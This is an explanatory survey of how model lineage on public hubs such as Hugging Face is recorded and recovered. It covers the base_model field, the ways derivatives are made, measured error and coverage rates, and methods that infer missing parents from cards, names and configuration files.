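# Mapping the family tree of models on public hubs

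## What a family tree of models records

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload trained AI models and download other people's. The largest is Hugging Face. Much of what people post there is an altered version of a model already on the site, uploaded under a new name. A family tree of models, or more exactly a lineage graph, records which models came from which.

Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese business-news article on Hugging Face's summer figures, the total grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 new models a day. Of all models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures, counts over 170,000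 models in a single family, those built on the Qwen series from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Each upload is a repository, a folder of files with its own web page. Most of it is weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that each file in the common safetensors format opens with a short index of every tensor's name, shape and position. A program can therefore fetch selected pieces without downloading the whole model, which is roughly 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. The repository usually also contains a configuration file, config.json, which lists the model's design, number of layers and width.

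The model card is a README file in which the uploader describes the model for human readers. Structured fields at the top hold the licence, language, training datasets and so on. The hub combines these fields with its own records, such as download counts and the upload date, into a metadata record that programs can query. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected that record for 1.86 million models. They warn that the dates start on 2 March 2022, because the hub gave that date to everything older. The upload date also does not show when a model was trained.

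The most important field for a family tree is base_model, where the uploader names the model or models an upload came from. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* lists four possible relations between an upload and its base model: finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. The hub infers the relation unless the uploader specifies it. The field is optional and nobody checks it, and in 2025 fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed.

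### How one model becomes another

A root model is trained from scratch, starting from random weights, so it has no parent. Every other model is a derivative, made by altering the weights of an earlier model or combining the weights of several. The models it was made directly from are its parents. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on back to the root. Models that share a parent are siblings.

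Fine-tuning is the plainest way to make a derivative. The developer loads the parent's weights and carries on training, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats the step as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \mathrm{FT}(\theta_{\text{parent}}, D)$$

where θ stands for a model's full set of weights and D for the new training data. Any of the numbers may change, but they typically change very little, and the network's internal units stay in the same order. That is why a parent can still be recognisable in its child's weights.

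An adapter leaves the parent model's weights unchanged. In the most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to W when the model runs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using thin matrices of rank 16 reduces the number of trained values from almost 17 million to about 131,000. Many uploaders post only the thin matrices. Such a file contains none of the parent's weights, so it can't be compared directly with the parent.

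Quantization stores a model's existing weights with fewer digits, without any training, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A simple 8-bit scheme scales each tensor so that every weight rounds to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, each step is worth 0.01, and a weight of 0.5034 becomes 50, which converts back to 0.50. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

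A merge combines the weights of two or more parents by arithmetic. The crudest recipe averages them, number by number. A more general one, task arithmetic, starts from a shared base model B and adds a portion λ of the change that each parent W underwent:

$$W_{\text{merge}} = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$$

Merging needs tensors of matching shape, so the parents of a merge are normally already related. Hugging Face's documentation shows a real model card that lists two parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4.

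People also apply these steps in sequence, for example by fine-tuning a merge and then quantizing the result. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) identified 155 distinct sequences, 86 of which never appeared in the metadata that uploaders had declared.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student takes on the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights, so the teacher is not its parent. The student's weights start either as random numbers or as a copy of a third model's weights. In the second case, the third model is the parent, even if the student sounds like the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir put distillation out of scope for their tool because no comparison of weights could detect it.

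Models also depend on one another in ways that leave no trace in the weights, for example when one generates another's training data or grades its answers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced such dependencies for seven released models, mainly through documentation and training code, and found a network of 2,526 items and 9,112 links. Olmo 3 Instruct alone, which has unusually open documentation, had 409 upstream items. A lineage graph in the stricter sense leaves out nearly all of this network because it covers only descent by weights.

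### Why the tree is really a graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. Its Model Atlas is a directed acyclic graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of models, each at a particular point in its training, and E is the set of arrows between them. An arrow runs from u to v when somebody transformed the weights of u into those of v. Models and arrows can also carry information, such as a model's accuracy or the data used in a fine-tuning run.

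"Acyclic" means that no route along the arrows ever leads back to where it began. The reason is simply time: a developer needs the parent's finished weights before making the child, so a loop would require a model to exist before itself. (*Towards Imputation* does speak of "cyclic change", but the cycle there is in the methods, with developers going from fine-tuning to merging and back again. Each round still produces a new model.)

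An invented family of six shows how this works.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | trained from scratch | none |
| Birch | fine-tuned on medical text | Alder |
| Cedar | fine-tuned on computer code | Alder |
| Damson | merged from two models | Birch, Cedar |
| Elm | quantized | Damson |
| Fir | trained as an adapter | Birch |

This family would be a tree without Damson and its copy Elm. In a tree, every model except the root has exactly one parent, so exactly one route leads from the root to any model. Damson has two parents, and two routes lead to it from Alder, one through Birch and one through Cedar. The family also has six arrows, one more than a tree of six models has.

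Many real model families are trees because none of their members was made by merging other models. Laufer and colleagues describe one with 147 members over five generations, descended from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Granite had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

A merge is a serious problem for a method that assumes a tree, because the method will report one parent where there are two. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* also assumes that every model in the family is available for inspection, which will often be false on a public hub. If Damson's maker had never published it, Elm would appear to have come straight from Birch and Cedar, or from Alder.

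### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether one model is derived from another involves at least four separate questions, and a method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Two models count as related here if some of their weights come from a common source; a shared design is not enough. OpenLLaMA has tensors of the same shapes as Meta's Llama models, but its developers trained it independently, so the two are unrelated. In the invented family, all fifteen pairs are related, including Cedar and Fir, which nobody combined.

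In eleven of the fifteen pairs, one model is the ancestor of the other. The models in the other four pairs (Birch and Cedar, Cedar and Fir, Damson and Fir, Elm and Fir) are siblings or more distant cousins. Identifying the ancestor in a pair requires evidence beyond a similarity score, because Alder resembles Birch exactly as much as Birch resembles Alder.

Only six pairs consist of a direct parent and its child. Elm has four ancestors, but its only parent is Damson, so a method that names Alder as the parent has found an ancestor but not the parent. The parent is hard to identify when the candidates are closely related. Bin Adil and Aamir mention that a fine-tuned model can match both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, which are themselves closely related, and their tool then reports a tie. Choosing the model with the most similar metadata can also mislead, because Laufer and colleagues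 found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent have, on average, more similar metadata than a parent and its child.

A family tree records how each child model was made from its parent, because the method affects what anyone can infer about one from the other. Quantization should leave Elm behaving much like Damson, whereas fine-tuning may have changed Birch a good deal. For a merge, the record also has to list the parents that were combined. *Witness Overlap* (2026) usually places a merge correctly below the root that its parents share, but it does not identify those parents.

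Which of the answers matters depends on who wants the map. A rights holder mostly cares about ancestry. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, the group's files disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

Someone who has found a flaw in a model needs to look at its descendants instead. If Birch's medical data turns out to contain errors, Damson, Elm and Fir need checking, but Cedar does not. Later training may have removed the fault from those three, but checking them is much less work than checking a whole hub.

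Researchers who study the ecosystem want large numbers of links between parent models and their derivatives, each labelled by type. Horwitz and colleagues found from declared links that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive towards permissive terms over successive generations of models, sometimes in conflict with the parent's licence.

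### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a method has to find every model derived from Alder. There are five, and the search also covers twenty unrelated uploads. The method flags Birch, Cedar, Elm and one of the unrelated uploads.

Precision is the share of flagged models that are true derivatives, here three of four, or 75%. Recall is the share of true derivatives that the method flags, here three of five, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that the method flags, here one of twenty, or 5%.

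Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, and on a hub they differ greatly. If the same method, with the same 5% false-positive rate, searches among 2,000 unrelated models, it flags about a hundred of them alongside the same three true derivatives, and precision falls to roughly 3%. It falls only because the search includes far more unrelated models, which is normal on a site with three million uploads.

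Precision and recall apply to arrows too. Suppose a method proposes five arrows: Alder to Birch, Alder to Cedar, Birch to Damson, Birch to Fir, and Alder to Elm. Four are correct, so precision is 80%. The family has six arrows, so recall is 67%. The wrong arrow, Alder to Elm, would have counted as correct if the task were to name an ancestor, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four questions it refers to.

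The right balance between these errors depends on how the flags are used. A researcher counting merges can tolerate some wrong links, but they are unacceptable in a tool that publicly names developers as copiers. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool could make, so they set its thresholds to favor precision at the expense of recall.

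## How complete and accurate declared parents are

Uploaders to Hugging Face can fill in a model's metadata, including the base_model field, through a form on the website, by editing the text directly, or with a Python library. Many training libraries also add metadata automatically when they upload a model, so a developer can declare a fine-tuned model's parent without ever looking at the field.

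Machine-written cards are common. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in about 30% of derivatives' cards, all of them for fine-tuned models or adapters. Merging software doesn't leave that phrase, but Horwitz and colleagues report that a few popular libraries produce many of the hub's merges and typically list the parents in the card.

The entry for a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a quantized copy is a single name in the form owner/model, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta. The entry for a merge is a list of two or more names. Uploaders can state the relation in a second entry, base_model_relation. The documentation doesn't explain how the hub infers the relation when they don't.

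The hub uses these entries to draw a "model tree", a box on the model's page that shows its base model. Visitors can also search for all the models that name a given model as their base. Each entry also becomes a tag in the model's metadata, and Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from those tags.

Mistakes in declared parents persist easily because, as Stalnaker points out in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, a model with a mistyped parent still runs. With ordinary software, the installer needs the list of packages the software depends on, so people notice errors in it. Stalnaker collected the metadata of 760,460 models in July 2024 and found 310 that named the same parent at least twice. One of them, otherwise well documented, named it 64 times.

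### Five defects

The simplest defect is an empty parent field. One model, *sd15*, from the account ckpt, had a blank card and 33,004 downloads in one month. The only clue to its parent was its name, which suggests Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Many uploaders who leave the field empty do name the parent further down the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found the right parent in the body of the card for 54.3% of 2,055 test links.

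A declaration can also be too vague, naming a family or a distant ancestor instead of the parent. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, uses such labels. *GEMRec Roster*, a dataset that includes Civitai models, has a baseModel column with only five distinct values, including SD 1.4, SD 1.5 and SD 2.1. A model called Arabic Abaya is labeled SD 1.5, but the label could well be the same if its maker had started from a later derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

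Researchers sometimes use "base model" in this looser sense as well. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 98% of the language models it studied have configuration files that give the base model. The share can be this high on a hub where most models name no parent because these base models are families, so a fine-tuned copy of a fine-tuned copy of Llama counts as Llama. The 52,227 releases have only 299 base models between them, led by Llama, BERT and Mistral.

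Leaving out the owner's name causes a similar problem. Stalnaker found 16,477 cases in which uploaders gave only the second half of the parent's name, such as "roberta-base". Most presumably meant the well-known FacebookAI/roberta-base, but 39 other models on the hub had the same second half.

Some model cards name the correct parent but misstate how the model was derived from it. The repository lthn/lemma holds a derivative of Google's Gemma 4 that its card described for a while as a quantized copy. Snider and Virgil explain in *docs*, the note attached to the correction, that the maintainers had merged a component called LEK into the weights, which makes the model a fine-tune. The repository distributes its weights as GGUF, a file format used mostly for quantized models, which may explain the wrong label.

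The corrected lineage includes a "namespace fork" between Google's model and lemma. The fork is apparently just a copy under the maintainers' own account name, but they label that step a finetune too. None of the hub's four relations fits a plain copy.

Horwitz and colleagues found the same kind of error while reading model cards. Some models were wrongly labeled as quantized, and others were missing the label. They suggest checking the tensors' number format instead. In the data they published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, the relation column has eleven distinct values, although the hub documents four.

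A wrong parent is harder to spot, because the name is valid and the model tree looks normal. ZXC172 describes *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* as a preserved copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model tree on the same page lists version 1.4 as the base model. A reader can notice the contradiction only because the uploader also wrote a description.

Some false entries are easier to find, because any loop in the declared links contains at least one. Stalnaker detected 684 loops, 675 of which were models listed as their own parent. In another 1,416 cases, an uploader had listed a model in the field for training datasets. This may be a mistake, or the model's outputs may have served as training data, in which case the model isn't a parent.

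An entry can also be correct when the uploader writes it and break later. Every model on the hub has a permanent identifier, but uploaders refer to parents by their readable names, which stop working when the owner deletes the model. The most notable case is Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its publisher, Runway, took down the original page, according to Comfy-Org's archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Horwitz and colleagues counted 3,038 broken references to that page. Of the 33,870 source models they identified, 1,612, or nearly 5%, were no longer available.

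Someone mapping the tree can repair some of this damage. Horwitz and colleagues put the missing model back into their graph and reconnected its children by hand. The archive copy includes a file identical to the lost original, so the weights can still be compared, though they are stored under a different name from the one in the old references.

Renaming does less harm as long as the hub redirects the old name to the new one. Stalnaker traced 596 renamed models, but warns that it is unclear how long the redirects last or what happens if somebody else takes the old name. Another 2,501 declarations matched no model at all. Some of these parents may be private, deleted, hosted elsewhere or mistyped. The later data has more broken references than that to Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, presumably because Runway removed the model's page between the two data collections.

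### How many models name a parent

The best dated count is in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a study of licences by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026). On 8 August 2025, 568,496 of the hub's 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a base_model entry. This agrees with the "fewer than 30%" that Horwitz and colleagues had given for a somewhat smaller hub. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on Hugging Face, shows a higher figure.

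| Source | Date of the data | Models counted | Share naming a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | July 2024 | 760,460 | at most about 36% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | 2025 | over 1.5 million | under 30% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 8 August 2025 | 1,922,385 | 29.6% |
| Librarian Bots | undated, on display in June 2026 | 886,925 | 37.95% |

The 2024 figure is an upper limit calculated from the 274,104 parent-child links in Stalnaker's data. Every model with an identifiable parent contributes at least one link, so at most 36% of the models had an identifiable parent.

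The Librarian Bots figure covers a much smaller part of the hub. When the tool displayed it in June 2026, Hugging Face listed 2,941,908 models, over three times as many as the tool had counted. This is partly because the tool skips models with no more than one recent download. The count may also be old, since the page doesn't show when it took place. The tool recognises a parent only if the entry is a single name, so it counts a merge with two listed parents as having none. The 37.95% figure is therefore probably too low for the models it covers. Models that people download may be better documented than the rest, but an undated count is weak evidence for that.

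There seems to be no count of the whole hub from 2026. The hub grew by about 1.27 million models between August 2025 and October 2026, so two fifths of the models now on it are newer than the latest reliable figure.

These percentages don't measure the field's recall, because some models with an empty field are root models with no parent to declare. For example, more than 5,600 models in Stalnaker's data share the name ppo-LunarLander-v2, which comes from a beginners' exercise in training a small game-playing program, normally from scratch.

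Recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 1.35 million models without an entry in August 2025 were derivatives. Assuming all the existing entries were right, recall was 81% if a tenth of those models were derivatives and 46% if half were.

No comparable counts seem to exist for other hubs, including Civitai and Alibaba's ModelScope. Counting filled fields on Civitai would give little information about parents anyway, since a label like SD 1.5 covers a whole family of models.

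### Missing cards and missing parents

Some surveys measure documentation by whether a model has a card, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it has a declared parent. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67.04% of their 1.86 million models. The base_model entry is part of the card, so a model without a card cannot have a declared parent. Their data and those of Jewitt and colleagues both date from around mid-2025, and together they suggest that about 30% of models had a declared parent, 37% had a card but no declared parent, and 33% had no card.

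The share of models without a card is easy to confuse with the share without a declared parent. Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a card at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. They also give "over 60%" for the unknown part of their atlas, which they attribute mainly to uploaders who don't name the parent. Going by the later counts, both figures for missing cards are too high, and the figure for missing parents should be about 70%.

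The relation type is often missing too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* examined 317,133 language models and found over half of the entries for licence and "reuse method", its term for the relation, empty. The paper also states that parent-child links exist for all models on Hugging Face, which cannot be right given the counts above. Even in its own sample, methods that depend on existing links and metadata could make no prediction for 7.5% to 16.6% of models.

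### How often the declared parent is wrong

Nobody appears to have measured how often the base_model field is wrong. Doing so would require checking a random sample of declared links against independent evidence, such as the weights.

In two projects, researchers read model cards by hand, but neither project aimed to check the declared parents. Stalnaker read 100 cards and reports on their documentation, licences and requests for citation, but not on whether the parents were right.

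*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered the 200 most downloaded models of every week from June 2020 to August 2025, which came to 2,875 different models and 49.6% of all downloads. Four paid annotators with a background in machine learning recorded, among other things, whether each model reused another model's weights and, if so, that model's exact name on the hub. Using the same design or code alone did not count.

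Longpre and colleagues labeled models in more detail than the hub does. They separate supervised fine-tuning (21% of downloads) from continued pretraining (16%), in which a developer trains the parent further on large amounts of general text. The hub has only "finetune" for both. Their target of at least 90% accuracy applies to their annotators, not to uploaders, and they do not seem to have compared the two.

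Such a comparison would be useful, but it would probably make the field look more accurate than it is. The instructions told annotators to check the model card, "often under base model", as well as the repository and any paper, so an annotator may have copied a wrong parent from the card. The sample also consists of the hub's most popular models, where users are most likely to notice an error.

Automatic checks find only some kinds of mistake. Stalnaker's unmatched names and self-references together equal little more than 1% of the links in that dataset. Horwitz and colleagues analysed over 400,000 declared links and found that the parent has the earlier upload date in 99.73% of them. That makes the declared order plausible but doesn't confirm that the right parent was named. A link that names Llama instead of Mistral, or the grandparent instead of the parent, still passes the date check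 if the named model is older than the upload, and a popular base model nearly always is. The other 0.27% aren't necessarily wrong, because a developer can upload a child before its parent.

The missing error rate is a problem for the whole field because researchers often treat declared parents as correct when they test automatic methods. Horwitz and colleagues did this after going through the 800 largest groups of connected models by hand to fill in missing entries, but they do not report how many existing entries were wrong.

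### Which models have a declared parent

Models with a declared parent are not a random sample of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that models in family trees almost always have a card, while models outside them lack one far more often. This is partly because a derivative is only placed in a tree if its card names a parent, but other factors also affect who names one.

Software probably has the biggest influence on whether a model's parent is declared. A popular library may record the parent automatically, while someone using a home-made script has to remember to write it in. This could distort comparisons between fields. For example, language models have a much higher rate of declared merges than vision models, which may partly reflect better record-keeping by the tools that merge language models. Laufer and colleagues add that the hub's forms and automatic text have changed over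 the years, so differences between old and new uploads can come from the website rather than the models.

Developers may also be less likely to declare a parent model when it is their own. Stalnaker followed declared links from root models down to models without children, and in 82.9% of these chains the owner of the last model owned none of the others. This suggests that developers mostly build on other people's models, though Stalnaker notes that they may also leave the parent field empty when they build on their own.

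Even large, popular models can be poorly documented. OpenAI's clip-vit-large-patch14-336, an image-and-text model, had 5.8 million downloads and an almost empty card when Stalnaker looked. For another 7,258 models, the hub's data interface would not supply the card information, nearly always because users had to accept the owner's terms first, so Stalnaker had to copy it from the web page. This was especially common for models from large companies such as Google and Meta and for models that relied on them, so a survey that skipped these would miss parts of some of the most important families.

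Anyone who wants to hide where a model came from will leave the parent field empty or fill it in falsely. Rights holders care most about these cases, and a sample of honest declarations contains none of them. A method that works well on declared links may therefore do worse on these models.

### Filling the gaps by hand

People can propose changes to one another's model cards, and the owner decides whether to accept them. Much of the organised work of this kind comes from *Librarian Bots*, a project of Hugging Face's machine-learning librarian, Daniel van Strien. Besides the tool that counts base models, the project publishes datasets and other tools for improving the hub's metadata.

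Some of the edits are to models from large companies. In *add base model metadata*, van Strien, posting as davanstrien, proposed adding the missing field to an IBM model so that the hub would display its links to other models. Around the end of November 2024, van Strien made the same suggestion to NVIDIA in *Add base model metadata*, explaining that a model tree would help people find fine-tuned and quantized versions. Both companies accepted. They had no obvious reason to hide the parents, which suggests that many empty fields are oversights.

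Hugging Face staff have also occasionally written whole model cards. Stalnaker found two for Microsoft's TrOCR, which reads text in images, each with a note that the team releasing the model had not written a card.

Every such edit needs somebody who knows the right parent and an owner who responds. If the share of models with no named parent is still what it was in August 2025, about 1,750 of the roughly 2,500 models uploaded to the hub each day have none.

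## Recovering links from model cards, names and configuration files

The easiest way to find a missing parent is to read what the uploader, or the uploader's software, has already written. A program can do this for a whole hub without opening any weight files, because the hub's interface returns each model's tags and card fields, and a configuration file is only a few kilobytes.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, needed a family tree to work out which models had redirected later development. They collected metadata for 2,556,240 models as of 3 February 2026. For each one, their program takes the parent from the first of these sources that names one:

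1. the tags beginning with "base_model:", which the hub creates from the uploader's entry
2. an adapter's configuration, which names the parent that the adapter runs on
3. the base_model entry in the card's own metadata

The program found a usable link for 750,495 models, or 29.4%. This is the closest thing to a whole-hub count for 2026, and it is almost the same as the 29.6% that Jewitt and colleagues found six months earlier from the base_model entry alone. The extra sources therefore seem to add little, which makes sense because the tags and the card metadata are two copies of the same entry, and only the adapter's configuration is a separate record.

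A fixed order also hides conflicts. If the tag names one parent and the adapter's configuration names another, the program keeps the tag without comparing the two, so it misses an easy warning that one of them is wrong.

After Wei and colleagues removed empty values, self-references and links of unclear type, their graph had 685,139 models in 29,362 separate groups. The largest group, with 299,490 models, includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which different organisations trained separately and to different designs. Only models that list parents from more than one family can connect them. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, lists an image model from Google and a language model from Qwen, and appears in the graph as a merge. Nobody could average those two models' weights, so Eagle presumably joins them as separate components. The links between families must come from composites like this or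 from mistakes.

### Traces that software leaves

Developers usually load and save language models with Hugging Face's transformers library. The library can record where it loaded a model from in the _name_or_path entry of config.json. If the developer then trains the model and uploads the result, the entry often still contains the parent's name. For instance, the configuration of a chatbot called rockchatbot contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", a parent that the chatbot's name does not indicate.

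*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* uses the load path first, and the card's base_model entry only when the path is missing or incomplete. Together, the two sources gave some text for 93.46% of 317,133 language models. That is far more than the share of models with a declared parent, but much of the text is useless. A load path can point to a folder on the developer's own machine, as in a compressed model by the company PrunaAI whose path is /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x.

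After dropping such paths and any parents outside their own collection, the researchers had 150,951 parent-child links. They therefore found a usable parent for at most half of the models with some text. The share is probably lower across the whole hub, because the sample includes only language models with a task label and a readable configuration file.

The load path and the model card never conflicted in models that had both. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because training software may well have copied the same path into both.

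A model's name can help identify its parent when the path doesn't. The model with the temporary folder is called PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, which includes the parent's owner (bigscience), the parent's name (bloomz-560m) and the method (4-bit quantization). But a program has to guess where the owner's name ends, because PrunaAI replaced the usual slash with a hyphen. Other uploaders leave the owner out, as in bartowski/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GGUF, a quantized copy of Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Names like these give a shortlist of possible parents. Quantized copies are probably the easiest to match because their makers want people to recognise the original.

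### Reading the card's text

Card text is messier than metadata. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* excludes it because many cards mention unrelated models for comparison. A test from November 2026 suggests that this judgment was too pessimistic, at least for fine-tuned models.

HuggingBench is a set of prediction tasks built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's metadata. One task is to name the parent of a derivative model. It has 2,055 test links, 94% of them to fine-tuned models, and its card texts omit the metadata header, so a program can't look up the base_model entry. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Michał Podstawski tried a method that needs no training, which extracts every model name from the card and ranks the names in order of appearance. With this method, he found the right parent named in the card for 54.3% of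 links.

The usual score for such rankings is mean reciprocal rank. For each model, a method scores 1 if it ranks the right parent first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if the right parent is missing. Suppose it ranks the right parent first for one model and fourth for another, and misses it for a third. Its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

Card reading scored 0.542, almost the same as the share of links with the right parent anywhere on the list, so when the parent was listed, it must nearly always have come first. Comparisons with other models therefore caused almost no errors. One likely reason is that automatically generated cards tend to name the parent in a standard opening sentence. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatic text, which leaves less text but makes it easier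 for a program to read.

TransE, the best method in the original benchmark, uses only the graph of known links among models, datasets, papers and users, not the text. It gives every item a position in an abstract space and every type of link a shift. To find a parent, it applies the "fine-tuned from" shift to the child's position and ranks models by how close they are to the resulting point. It averaged 0.549 in Podstawski's three repeat runs, practically the same as card reading.

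Card reading and TransE work much better together than alone. Podstawski ranked the names from the card first and all other candidates after them in TransE's order, which raised the score to 0.831. Card reading accounts for 0.542 of that. The remaining 0.289 comes from the 45.7% of links where the card doesn't name the parent, so TransE averages about 0.63 on those links.

These scores come from models whose uploaders had declared a parent. Card reading would probably do worse on the rest of the hub, where far more models have no card. TransE has a similar weakness, because it has no data to use for a model with no recorded links.

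Comparing whole cards would be a poor substitute for extracting names, because the most similar card would often belong to another of the uploader's models instead of the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* reports a typical similarity of 0.40 between two models from the same publisher, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare words more weight. In a sample of derivatives, the typical score between a child and its parent was only 0.13 to 0.22.

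### Filling in attributes on known links

Even when a model's parent is known, its licence or the type of relation to its parent may be missing. The simplest remedy is to copy the missing value from related models. Horwitz and colleagues group siblings that have no children of their own and fill each gap with the most common value in the group. This got the licence right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common licence overall. For relation type, the figures were 80% and 61%.

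The test scores of a model's relatives can also predict its own score. In the Mistral-7B family of about 17,500 models, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest scored relatives predicted its score with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the baseline.

SemFin, which *Towards Imputation* introduced in June 2026, doesn't need a model's relatives. It uses the names of the entries in config.json, without their values, and the model's tags on the hub. Changes to a model often show up in these names and tags. In 99.1% of cases where a child gains the tag "gptq", a quantization method, its configuration also gains an entry for the number of bits. SemFin's developers removed any word that exactly matched an answer, such as "finetune", and trained a separate classifier for each of five fields.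 They then tested SemFin on 16,579 models kept out of training and compared it with their own version of the sibling vote.

| Field | SemFin | Sibling vote, SemFin's test | Sibling vote, Horwitz and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type (such as BERT or Llama) | 97.7% | 98.2% | 81% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% | 84% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% | 79% |
| Relation type | 83.2% | 68.0% | 80% |
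| Licence | 74.2% | 65.3% | 85% |

The third column counts only the models for which the vote produced a result. On those models, SemFin is clearly better at task, relation type and licence. But the sibling vote did much worse on relation type and licence here than in the test by Horwitz and colleagues, where it beat SemFin's licence score by about eleven points. SemFin's developers had to rebuild the vote from its published description, and the two tests used different models, so it's hard to tell which method is better for those two fields.

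The 83.2% relation-type score measures only agreement with keyword rules, because those rules supplied the "correct" answers. Under these rules, "4bit" means quantized and "chat" or "instruct" means fine-tuned. Each model also gets only one label, even if its maker merged it and then quantized it.

SemFin's classifier only labels links that its developers had already taken from load paths and base_model entries, so it doesn't find unknown parents. Entry names could hardly identify a parent anyway. A child keeps 98.2% of its parent's entries on average, so the members of a large family look much alike.

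This affects how to read the study's most striking result, that the number of traceable chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788. A chain here is a route from a root to a model without children, with every step labeled by relation type. The links behind the new chains were already known, and what they lacked was labels. The abstract describes the change as an expansion of 75.9%, but the total actually more than quadrupled. The 75.9% is the share of the final total that had been hidden:

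$$\frac{131{,}788 - 31{,}795}{131{,}788} \approx 75.9\%$$

SemFin labeled 167,089 models, and at its tested error rate about 28,000 of those labels would be wrong. Such errors matter most for rare types. Chains consisting only of pruning, which removes less important parts of a network, covered 91 models before SemFin and 3,493 after. Keyword rules had found 601 pruned models in the entire dataset. The increase could be real, but a small share of mislabeled fine-tuned models would be enough to produce it.

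### When the uploader hides the parent

Suppose the maker of Birch, the invented medical model fine-tuned from Alder, wants to pass it off as trained from scratch. The maker can clear the base_model entry, which also removes the tag, then rewrite the card, choose a name without "Alder", and delete the load path. The model still runs, just as PrunaAI's model runs with a path to a temporary folder on somebody else's machine. An adapter is slightly harder to disguise because it needs its parent, but its maker can add it to the parent's weights and upload the result as a complete model.

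The hub keeps earlier versions of files, so a reader may be able to undo changes made after the upload. If the maker cleans the files before uploading them, the hub has no earlier version.

SemFin argues that a configuration file is reliable evidence because nobody can alter it arbitrarily without breaking the model. That is true of entries such as the number of layers, which have to match the weights, but not of the load path. The entries that Birch's maker can't change would also fit Alder, every fine-tuned copy of Alder, and any unrelated model with the same design.

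False metadata about a model's parent is worse than missing metadata. If Birch's maker enters an unrelated model, Willow, in both the card and the load path, every method described so far will identify Willow as the parent, and the sources will appear to confirm one another. A sibling vote might then give Birch the licence of Willow's derivatives. A developer can also create a false link by accident, by copying a sibling's configuration file and forgetting to change the path.

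None of these studies tested its method on files from which someone had deliberately removed traces of the parent model, so their results apply to cases where the uploader forgot to fill in a field but the parent's name still appears in the card or was recorded by the software. Finding a parent that someone has hidden requires evidence from the model's weights or behaviour.

### Preventing the gaps

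Some researchers would rather have the hub record a model's lineage when it is uploaded. They would base this record on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check its security and licences. An AI bill of materials would record a model's origin, licence, training data and intended use. Two standards for such lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already cover AI models, but much of the information needed to fill them in is missing from the hub. SemFin's developers want hubs to scan configuration files at upload and fill in what they can, or at least suggest entries for the uploader to confirm.

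Horwitz and colleagues think forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail". They compare it to documenting computer code, which everyone recommends but few people do. They add that stricter rules would not help document the millions of models already online and would probably never capture everything people want to know.

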